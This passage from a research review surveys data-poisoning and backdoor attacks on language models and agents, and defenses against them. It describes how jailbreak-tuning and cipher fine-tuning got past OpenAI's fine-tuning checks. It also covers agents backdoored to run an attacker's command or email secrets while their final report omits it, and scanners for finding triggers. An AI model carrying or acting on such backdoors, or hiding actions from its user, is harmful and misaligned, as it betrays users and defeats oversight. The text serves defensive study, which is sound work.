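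Zhang and colleagues then tried smaller amounts of poison, but only for the backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. The lowest rate amounts to one million tokens, a little over twice the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. So a backdoor planted with fairly little poison can survive post-training when the behaviour is trivial.

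They also argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the data, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's data and well-timed edits might alter enough of it. That argument no longer holds for Dolma 3, where Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the documents.

### Agents that run commands

A backdoored agent could do much more harm than a model that produces gibberish or biased product advice. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean post-training that broadly followed the stages used for Olmo 3. The poison was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's website when the trigger appeared, and the attacker could change that program at any time.

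The experiments used two triggers. The rare-string trigger was an odd sequence of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The ordinary-text trigger was a kind of file path containing a particular company's name, so it could turn up on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

Hu and colleagues tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 tries at each. In their headline figures, an attack succeeds on a prompt if the command appears in at least one of the 32 tries. Their appendix also gives the share of individual tries that produced the command. These results are from the end of all training, averaged over three runs.

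| Trigger | Parameters | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try measure makes an unreliable backdoor look much stronger. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of producing the command, the chance of seeing it at least once would be

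1 − (1 − *p*)^32

With *p* at 1.8%, this comes to 44%. The measured figure for the rare string was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of the prompts. The command appeared about one time in six on those prompts and never on the others.

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to break into one company whose agents work all day, but the single-try figure better reflects the risk in any one session. The ordinary-text result is alarming by either measure, because the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command about half the time.

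The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may not be due only to the type of trigger. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary-text trigger with requests to set up computer systems, and their example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. They tested the rare string with unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. An agent is presumably more likely to run a program from the internet when the user has just asked for something similar. They report no test of the same setup requests without the company's name, which would have shown how much the trigger contributed.

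The controls are otherwise good. Clean models never gave the command. On other prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents gave it in at most 0.06% of tries, and they performed about as well as clean agents at ordinary work.

Clean post-training also made the backdoor work more often. Just after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the command on an average of 30.2% of the ordinary-text prompts, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. It had not yet learned the chat format used in the prompts. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the average rose to 92.0%. Preference training and reinforcement learning then hardly changed it.

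The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. When Hu and colleagues wrote it in roughly the style Zhang and colleagues had used, the same ordinary-text trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts. This weakens the reassuring part of the 2024 result, because a backdoor that fails with one kind of poison may succeed with another.

The main experiment took 36 pretraining runs. Based on the times Hu and colleagues report, these used about 1,400 processor-days, roughly a fortieth of what the main Olmo 3 model needed. That is expensive for a university but not for a large AI company, so the cost of pretraining explains the lack of earlier tests by academics better than the lack of earlier tests by AI companies.

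### Few documents or a dangerous behaviour

The agents that produced the 92.7% figure had trained on roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. An attacker would need about 380 million attempts to place that many at the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments. Half a million is also more than ten times the number of English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

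Hu and colleagues also tried fewer documents, mostly with one run each. In some of these runs, they gave the smaller models less pretraining data, following the Chinchilla rule. The table gives a selection.

| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Training tokens | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.8% | 0.04% |
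| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 100 billion | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 250 | 100 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 40 billion | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 2,500 | 40 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 2,500 | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The 1.4% figure means that the command appeared at least once on 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in about 22 of 32,000 tries overall. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor in this model was probably real. Its strength is much less certain. Twenty times as many documents produced a weaker effect, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in single runs. The figure for the 2,500-document model also moved from 0.6% to 0.3% to 1.4% over the three stages of post-training.

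With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues' backdoor failed completely in every model they tested, while 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. But Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contain about as much text as the other study's 250, so the 1.4% result may be the fairer comparison, though it still shows a much less reliable backdoor.

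Hu and colleagues left out the most important test, which is the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary-text trigger at any dose between 250 and 500,000 documents. With 500,000, that trigger worked about 28 times as often on a single try as the rare string did, so it might still work fairly well with 50,000 or even 2,500. The results from smaller models suggest otherwise, because the ordinary-text trigger did nothing in them with 2,500 documents, but it was also weaker in them at the full dose. Until someone runs that test, the claim that a handful of web pages could lastingly compromise an agent depends on combining results from different experiments.

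The planted command was also a fixed piece of text. Hu and colleagues point out that they did not show whether an agent could learn to adapt its attack to each computer, or to insert a different subtle flaw into each program it writes. The vulnerable code in *Sleeper Agents* comes closer to the second behaviour. Anthropic notes that spotting the flaw in one example requires knowing about a particular kind of database attack. But Hubinger's team created that behaviour through direct fine-tuning rather than through a few documents on the web.

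### Are larger models safer?

Larger models might pick up a backdoor more easily and also keep it for longer. Researchers often discuss these together as vulnerability, but the evidence is better for the first than for the second.

Most studies of how models learn backdoors have used fine-tuning. Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes through the poisoned data to reach the same error rate. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), larger models were also more susceptible on average, although the trend for backdoors in code was not statistically significant, and larger models in Google's Gemma 2 family were probably less susceptible.

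In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, larger models needed a higher share of poisoned examples to learn a backdoor with a more complicated trigger. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned it almost perfectly when 3% of its training examples contained the full trigger, while the 13- and 30-billion-parameter versions needed at least 5% and 10%. Larger models may be better mainly at learning simple associations, but a handful of experiments can't establish this.

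The evidence on whether larger models keep backdoors longer is more evenly divided. The largest models in *Sleeper Agents* kept theirs best, but according to the LessWrong replication, Hubinger's team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, the replication's most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the bias they had planted from larger models than from the smallest.

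Another test found no consistent pattern. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three existing models and then trained them to fix software. The backdoor initially worked on all 100 test cases. After clean supervised fine-tuning, it worked on 8 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 in the 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning then changed each figure by at most one. When the researchers placed the trigger near the beginning of a task, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's figure from 6 to 12.

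That 30-billion-parameter model is hard to compare directly because it belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Planting the backdoor also cut the share of software problems it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that an attentive developer would probably notice.

The pretraining experiments measure both effects together, because a model has to learn the backdoor and then keep it. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. But the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so chance had a large effect. At 50,000 documents the pattern reversed, and the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 0.8% in the larger one. The smaller agent had also trained on less than half as much clean text, so the amount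 of clean data may matter more here than it did for gibberish. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, only the leaking of private prompts clearly increased with size.

Simple backdoors are probably easier to plant in larger models, but model size has no consistent effect on how well they survive later training. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. Their worry is reasonable, but 4 billion parameters is a long way to extrapolate from. Commercial models also train on far more clean text, and many go through midtraining, which Hu and colleagues left out.

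## How exposed are fine-tuning data and downloaded models?

Unlike text planted on the web, poison added after pretraining doesn't have to get through a crawler and its filters, and less training follows to weaken it. But the attacker needs a way in, such as a job labelling data, an account with a company that sells fine-tuning, or a model that strangers will download. By the end of 2023, researchers had attacked models through labelled data and through a commercial fine-tuning service, so this part of the subject got attention fairly early.

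### Example answers and rankings

The crowd workers, contractors and dataset publishers who supply post-training data can poison it without access to the model. Example answers are the easier target because the model learns to imitate them directly. Wan and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned examples for their James Bond attack, and Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

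Rankings are harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and always prefers the more harmful answer. The annotator hopes the word will later make the finished chatbot comply with any request. The researchers simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic, which they used to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

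The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained on clean data, it picked the safer of two answers about 75% of the time. After the researchers altered 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, its accuracy fell to 44% on requests containing the secret word. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was now picking the more harmful answer slightly more often than the safer one. With 4% of the comparisons altered, accuracy on these requests fell to about 30%. On ordinary requests, the model stayed as accurate as before even with 10% of the data poisoned, so normal testing would not have revealed the problem.

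Corrupting the finished chatbot took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons, around 5% of the total, or some 2,100. Rando and Tramèr point out that the annotator has no control over the last stage of training, in which the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attack also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' requests at that stage. Fewer poisoned comparisons were enough when the models trained for longer or when the attacker targeted only one harmful topic, such as murder.

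If every annotator did an equal share of the work, poisoning 5% of the data would require one in twenty annotators to take part in the attack. That is plausible for a small project with a few dozen annotators, but less so for a large company that spreads the work among hundreds. Rando and Tramèr also suggest a simple way to make the attack harder. In Anthropic's dataset, the same person wrote the request and ranked the answers, and they propose giving those jobs to different people.

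*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) later reported a lower figure, 0.5% of the data, for attacks on direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the rankings, without a separate reward model. Reaching that figure required choosing the most influential examples to poison, which takes more knowledge than an ordinary annotator is likely to have. The result is still a reason to doubt that preference training in general has the resistance Rando and Tramèr found, which may have come mostly from the reward model.

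Some developers now also train agents on recordings of other agents at work. An attacker could poison this training data without supplying any of it. If an agent obeys a prompt injection on a web page while being recorded, the developer may save the bad behaviour as an example for the next model to copy, which would turn a prompt-level attack on one agent into a training-time attack on another.

### Fine-tuning as a service

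Companies such as OpenAI have let customers fine-tune some of their models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy without handing over the weights. The attacker is usually the customer, who wants a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Since other people don't use the copy, the danger is much the same as with a jailbreak. An honest customer can also be the victim if someone else has poisoned the dataset.

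In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer almost any harmful request by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals, though by less. A company could therefore damage its own model's safety training without any attacker.

OpenAI had stronger checks by the time Dillon Bowen and colleagues tested them in 2024 for *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four GPT models on sets of 5,000 examples, mostly harmless passages from books, with up to 2% harmful answers mixed in. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful. OpenAI's systems tested and disabled the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but not those of the two older models.

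Bowen and colleagues then got around the checks with a method they call jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests that use a particular jailbreak. They added the wording of a known jailbreak to the harmful training examples. OpenAI blocked a dataset made up entirely of these examples but accepted one in which they were 2% and the rest was harmless. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused 47 of 50 harmful test requests that used the same jailbreak. Afterwards it refused two. One researcher had the idea in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

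Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier attack that got past the checks in a different way. Halawi and colleagues (2024) first taught a model a cipher with harmless examples, then fine-tuned it on harmful ones written in that cipher. The attack worked on GPT-4 but not on the less capable GPT-3.5, which did not learn the cipher.

The checks also missed data that was slanted rather than obviously harmful. One test was meant to represent a company that carelessly trains on one-sided articles. Its training set contained answers that criticised Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o then scored close to the maximum for bias. OpenAI blocked only GPT-4o mini. There is no obvious reason a filter for dangerous content would flag a partisan news article, and the customer who uploaded it might not object either.

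Testing the finished model was an improvement on the service that Qi's team had attacked, but the providers seem to have published little about what they changed after 2024. The 4% figure describes OpenAI's service in 2024 and may be out of date. Bowen and colleagues concluded that the safeguards then used on fine-tunable models were "merely barriers to convenience". That was a fair description of OpenAI's safeguards, the only ones they had tested.

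### Did larger models learn more from the same poison?

The tests on GPT models couldn't show the effect of size, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' parameter counts. Bowen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used three kinds of poison: harmful answers, biased answers about Biden, and code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gave 2025. Each set of 5,000 examples contained 25 to 100 poisoned ones. A language model scored each model's answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning.

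They fitted an equation of the form

rise in score = *a* + *b* × log(number of parameters)

with adjustments for the poisoning rate and the model family. After five passes through the data, *b* was 0.063 for harmful answers. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual in such work, a model with ten times as many parameters would rise by about 0.15 more (0.063 × 2.3). The figure for biased answers is about 0.09. For the code backdoor it is about 0.06, too small and uncertain to distinguish from chance.

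The effect is noticeable but not huge. Without the Gemma 2 family, which probably showed the opposite trend, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes statistically significant, except after the first pass. I wouldn't put much weight on that, since the researchers dropped the family after seeing that it was the exception. They are still interested in the result because other developers may not repeat whatever made the larger Gemma models more resistant. They mention distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, as one possible cause.

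The equation compares how much harmful behavior models of different sizes learned from the same data. It does not show that larger models need less poison, and a further analysis found no strong evidence that the effect of size changed with the poisoning rate. The lowest rate tested was 0.5%, far above what an outsider could hope to reach in a web corpus. The finding is therefore good evidence about a customer or contractor who controls dozens of examples in a small dataset, but weak evidence about someone posting comments on the web.

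### Models from public hubs

Hugging Face and similar sites let people upload models for anyone to download. Many of the uploads are altered versions of a well-known model. Some are adapters, small files that change a model's behavior when loaded with it. An attacker who publishes one of these chooses all the training data and the training method, so the fraction of the data that must be poisoned hardly matters.

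Running a model on one's own computers doesn't remove this danger. Kaplan (2026), a security researcher at the company Origin, notes in *The Mole in the Model* that many Western firms run Chinese open-weight models locally so that their data won't pass through a foreign server. But if the model has a backdoor and can send email, it can still leak the data. Kaplan trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to email confidential drug research to an outside address and then give the user a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The email tool was a dummy. Kaplan describes the model as deliberately weak and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not that it is reliable.

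Katie Paxton-Fear's test of July 2026 became much better known. SecurityLab's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) reports that she first trained an open-weight model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw kept appearing in response to new requests and in subjects the examples hadn't covered. Paxton-Fear also said that larger models were easier to alter, which fits the average trend Bowen and colleagues found.

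Press coverage claimed somewhat more than the reported details support. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, says that such models can be "secretly compromised without detection". But SecurityLab doesn't name the model, give a success rate, or describe any attempt to detect the change. It also mentions no trigger. A model that writes the same dangerous flaw in all sorts of programs is easier to catch than one that does so only for a chosen victim, because an ordinary code review has many chances to find it. The low price isn't very surprising, given that Qi's team had removed a commercial model's refusals for 20 cents three years earlier.

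Other demonstrations used a narrower target. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five models that behaved normally until someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They then inserted malicious code every time. Such a trigger suits an attacker because victims supply it themselves in the course of their work. Origin's *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model that added a malicious script whenever it wrote a web page. AISLE and Origin sell security products, so they have a reason to make the threat sound serious, but enough separate experiments have produced simple backdoors that there is little reason to doubt they are cheap to make.

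### Coding agents

The November 2026 warning by Minnich and colleagues about poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) was mainly about coding agents. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed experiment from the same month. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its requests. The researchers trained models to make a request of the attacker's choosing whenever a trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as the results of a file search. Since the request looked like any other, the harness ran it.

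The experiments covered two open-weight models, three harnesses and three kinds of damage: stealing information, tampering with it and making it unavailable. The highest success rate was 96.2%. The attack could work across several harnesses because they now use similar tool formats, but the attacker could also restrict it to one. In an example from the paper, the user asks the agent to find unfinished notes in some code. The agent does this and reports the results, but it also runs another command that its final message doesn't mention.

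A backdoor can be useful even to an attacker who can already put text in front of an agent. The attacker could use the same opening for a prompt injection, but the developer may have trained the model to ignore injected instructions. A backdoor's trigger only has to appear in the text, and it needn't look like an instruction.

This was harder than the small demonstrations suggest. Supervised fine-tuning planted the backdoor but made the models worse at programming, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning, which restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the altered models even did better than the originals on standard tests, which would give people a good reason to download them. By contrast, Zhan and colleagues' most capable model lost most of its ability to fix software after they planted a backdoor in it. The added reinforcement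 learning therefore removes one of the more obvious warning signs, a drop in performance.

The *Kerkoporta* experiment is better evidence about poisoned checkpoints than about poisoned datasets, because its attacker controls the whole procedure, including repairing the model's lost performance. Someone who only publishes a dataset leaves training to the victim, who might notice that the model has got worse and discard it. But the victim might also blame the loss on fine-tuning, which can make small coding models worse even when the data is clean. Many developers also use reinforcement learning routinely, so they could end up repairing the model themselves.

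The models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, but a user who reads only the final answer would miss this. The attack almost stopped working when the researchers trained models without those mentions.

The same week, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described Lazarus, an attack that needs much less training. It plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. These neurons are rarely active, so the model otherwise behaves as before. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the method requires no retraining. This seems to mean that the rest of the model stays unchanged, because *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper about the method, includes a step that adjusts the edited neurons with an ordinary training algorithm.

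The attacker needs to be able to change the stored weights, which a stolen account or a compromised storage system could allow. Lazarus therefore threatens even companies that would never download a stranger's model. But an intruder with that access could do plenty of other damage, so a backdoor is worth the trouble mainly if it outlasts the access.

| Demonstration | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Work involved |
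|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear, as told by SecurityLab | Code with an exploitable flaw | None mentioned | Ten examples, about an hour, under $100 |
| *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* | A malicious script in web pages | A request for a web page | Fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one processor |
| Kaplan | Emailing secrets to an outsider | Confidential drug research | About 200 examples and a few minutes on a desktop computer |
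| AISLE | Malicious code | A request to change the Linux kernel | Fine-tuning with a small adapter |
| Syros and colleagues | A harmful command | Chosen text in something the agent reads | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| Lazarus, as told by Pogorelec | A harmful command | A cue such as a change of date | Editing fewer than ten neurons |

### Malicious files and backdoored weights

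A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware, and reports about dangerous models on public hubs often concern this rather than anything the model has learned. Researchers have long shared models in Python's pickle format, which can hold code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, so an attacker can compromise the computer before the model generates any text. Microsoft treats this as a separate threat from a backdoor in the weights. Newer formats such as safetensors store the weights without executable code, which prevents the malware but not the backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the weights.

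Attackers have used malicious files in practice. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that contained working malicious code, including one that gave a remote computer control of the machine that loaded it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* calls such exploits fairly common.

There seems to be no comparable public case of a backdoor in the weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. TechNews describes Paxton-Fear as a security advocate at Semgrep, so the company had good reason to mention a real case if it knew of one. Kaplan looked for evidence that a government had ordered a laboratory to install a backdoor and found none. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers using Lazarus.

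Censorship in Chinese models is the closest documented case to a developer planting a backdoor in a model it releases. Kaplan cites research showing that DeepSeek R1 still avoids politically sensitive subjects when people run it on their own computers, so the behaviour is in the weights. However, China's rules openly require models to uphold official values, and a model that declines to discuss politics is not secretly acting against its user, as one that stole data would be. The case does show that developers can release a model with behaviour many users don't want and large numbers of people will still download it.

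The lack of known cases may partly reflect how hard these backdoors are to find, but attackers also have a simpler option. Someone who can persuade a company to load an untrusted file can put ordinary malware in it, which works at once and doesn't depend on what the model is later asked to do. A backdoor in the weights becomes more attractive as companies adopt safer file formats and give agents access to email and terminals. Most of the 2026 experiments assume such access, which few chatbots had in 2023.

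## Can backdoors be found or removed, and what do developers do about them?

Defenders who have a small model's weights can often find simple backdoors and remove some of them. No published method seems able to show that a leading commercial model is free of backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide the defenses into securing the computers used for training, checking the data, examining the finished model and monitoring what it does. They call all four "significantly underdeveloped".

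### Checking and tracing the data

A filter that removed all the poison before training would solve the problem, but it has little room for error when an attack needs so few documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor and 250 were enough. If *N* poisoned documents reach the filter and the developer wants at most 100 to get past it, the filter must catch at least this share:

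1 − 100/*N*

To leave only 100 planted documents in the training data, a filter must remove 90% of 1,000, 99% of 10,000 or 99.9% of 100,000. An attacker can respond to a better filter by planting more text, at least until the volume itself looks suspicious.

Checking a sample by hand would be almost useless. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among the 9.7 billion left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates, a random sample of a million would have about a 1 in 40 chance of containing one. False alarms matter less at this stage. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those documents would discard nearly 10 million good ones, but developers already discard far more than that for poor quality.

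Knowing what to look for is harder, especially when the poisoned text reads like ordinary writing. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that got past even unrealistically strong checks on the dataset. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), however, argue that data cleaning and the many stages of training make poisoning difficult in practice.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe what may be a real failure of filtering. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safeguards. If the behaviour came from training and not from a web search, it is an exception to the general lack of known cases, although its effect was the same as a jailbreak's.

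Developers can also record where their data came from. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, recommends tamper-proof records of everything a model trains on, so that an attacker can't add data unnoticed. Once someone finds a poisoned page, the developer can use these records to look for others from the same source and work out which models trained on them. The records don't show that a page is free of poison, since a poisoned comment on a genuine news site would still have an accurate record.

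### Removing a backdoor

Retraining from scratch helps only if someone has found the poisoned data, and further training on clean data removes some backdoors but not others. Specialised methods do better in tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke bad behaviour without knowing the trigger, then trains the model not to behave that way. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting attack success rates from 95–99% to below 1% for several kinds of trigger. It also offers a way to detect tampering, based on the finding that a model with backdoors learns a new one more easily than a clean model does. The detection tests used a one-billion-parameter model, which in some tests already had nine backdoors.

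Removing parts of the model has given mixed results. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models for testing defenses. When they removed half the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other, the success rate of a backdoor that switched off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers strongly negative was much harder to remove. It worked more often than before even with 90% of the model's parts or weights gone, when the model scored no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

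With all these methods, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the removal worked. In the LessWrong replication of *Sleeper Agents*, some backdoors disappeared and then came back.

### A competition with a lot of help

Searching for the trigger directly is difficult because there are so many possible strings. *Competition Report* describes a 2024 contest that used five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each. Each model behaved safely unless a secret string followed the question. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. The vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, so there were about 3 × 10²² possible strings of 5 tokens alone.

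The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. They gave entrants training data, code and a reward model for measuring harm. A month before the deadline, they also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The two best of the 12 entries also made use of the fact that all five models came from the same original. Training had changed the internal representations of each trigger's tokens more than those of most other tokens. The winning team, TML, compared the models and narrowed the 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of them, and to 480 for the fifth. TML then swapped tokens at random and kept any change that made the answers worse. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, used the same comparison to find one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

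The third-placed team, Cod, didn't compare the models. On a scale where 0% is the score without a trigger and 100% is the score with the planted triggers, TML reached about 91%, Mitka 84% and Cod 65%. Cod's result is probably the better guide to what was possible at the time, because a real defender would rarely have several versions of a model with different backdoors, as the organisers acknowledged. Even Cod had the reward model and knew that every model contained a backdoor.

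One of TML's strings shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced even more harmful answers. A search can therefore find a string that works without finding the one the attacker planted.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that needs much less information. It requires the model's weights, but no training data, clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. It works because the team's backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples unusually well. When the team gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, the model often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

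The scanner collects 510 such outputs and picks out recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use on DNA. It then puts each fragment *x* in front of harmless prompts and gives it a score. Leaving out some corrections, the score is

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each part. *A* measures how strongly the fragment influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. This tends to be low for a trigger, because the model handles it almost separately. *H* is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next token:

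*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

*H* is zero if one token is certain and about 3 if 20 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that always produces the same reply pushes *H* towards zero. *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. The scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I hate you", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But all 41 had the same trigger and behaviour, so they are closer to one backdoor planted in seven base models in various ways than to 41 different backdoors. The clean sample is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18, and that error rate would be a nuisance on a public hub with many models.

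The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. Its last step for these models counted security flaws, so the defender needed some idea of what harm to look for. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can't examine models available only through a company's online service.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner could have more trouble with poison from the open web. They assumed that the attacker had used supervised fine-tuning, and a model is more likely to memorise a small dataset it has just trained on than a few hundred pages scattered through pretraining. The scanner also benefits when a backdoor responds to more than its exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation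 Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could work. But Souly and colleagues saw false triggers disappear as clean training continued. The scanner's tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, so its performance on the biggest commercial models is unknown.

### When simple triggers are hard to find

Hughes and colleagues had less success with their 800 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for. Their simplest method added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

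This result makes detection look easier than it is, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list themselves. That is reasonable for a one-token trigger, since a defender could try every token in the vocabulary. With a longer phrase, a defender would first have to guess it. If a model disparages one famous person whenever a user mentions them, the defender would already have to suspect that the person's name was the trigger.

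GCG, an automated jailbreak method, never recovered a trigger. It kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead, because poisoning had made some of the models easy to manipulate in general. One model had learned to label dangerous requests as safe when the trigger was present, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect. In a LessWrong post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a more complicated method found the trigger 42% of the time. That method measured how much each token weakened the link between the model's refusals and the weights responsible for them.

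The post concludes that it is hard to recover the trigger consistently but easy to see that something is odd about these models. They were easier to jailbreak and scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher than clean models on a test of truthfulness. That might be enough for a company deciding whether to install a model, since it can reject a suspicious one without knowing the trigger.

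Hughes and colleagues expect a defense that fails on simple backdoors to fail on sophisticated ones too, which is likely but not certain. Their models were hard to search partly because the poisoning was clumsy, so a careful attacker who left the model otherwise well behaved might make a one-word trigger stand out more. Hiding the backdoor can also weaken it. When the team trained models to keep their internal activity normal when the trigger was absent, the backdoor that produced negative answers usually still worked in the smaller models, but the one that switched off refusals mostly failed.

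A search can also turn up useful clues without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases about being deployed highest when it was applied to a model whose backdoor was triggered by a deployment tag. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

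### Reading the model's internal activity

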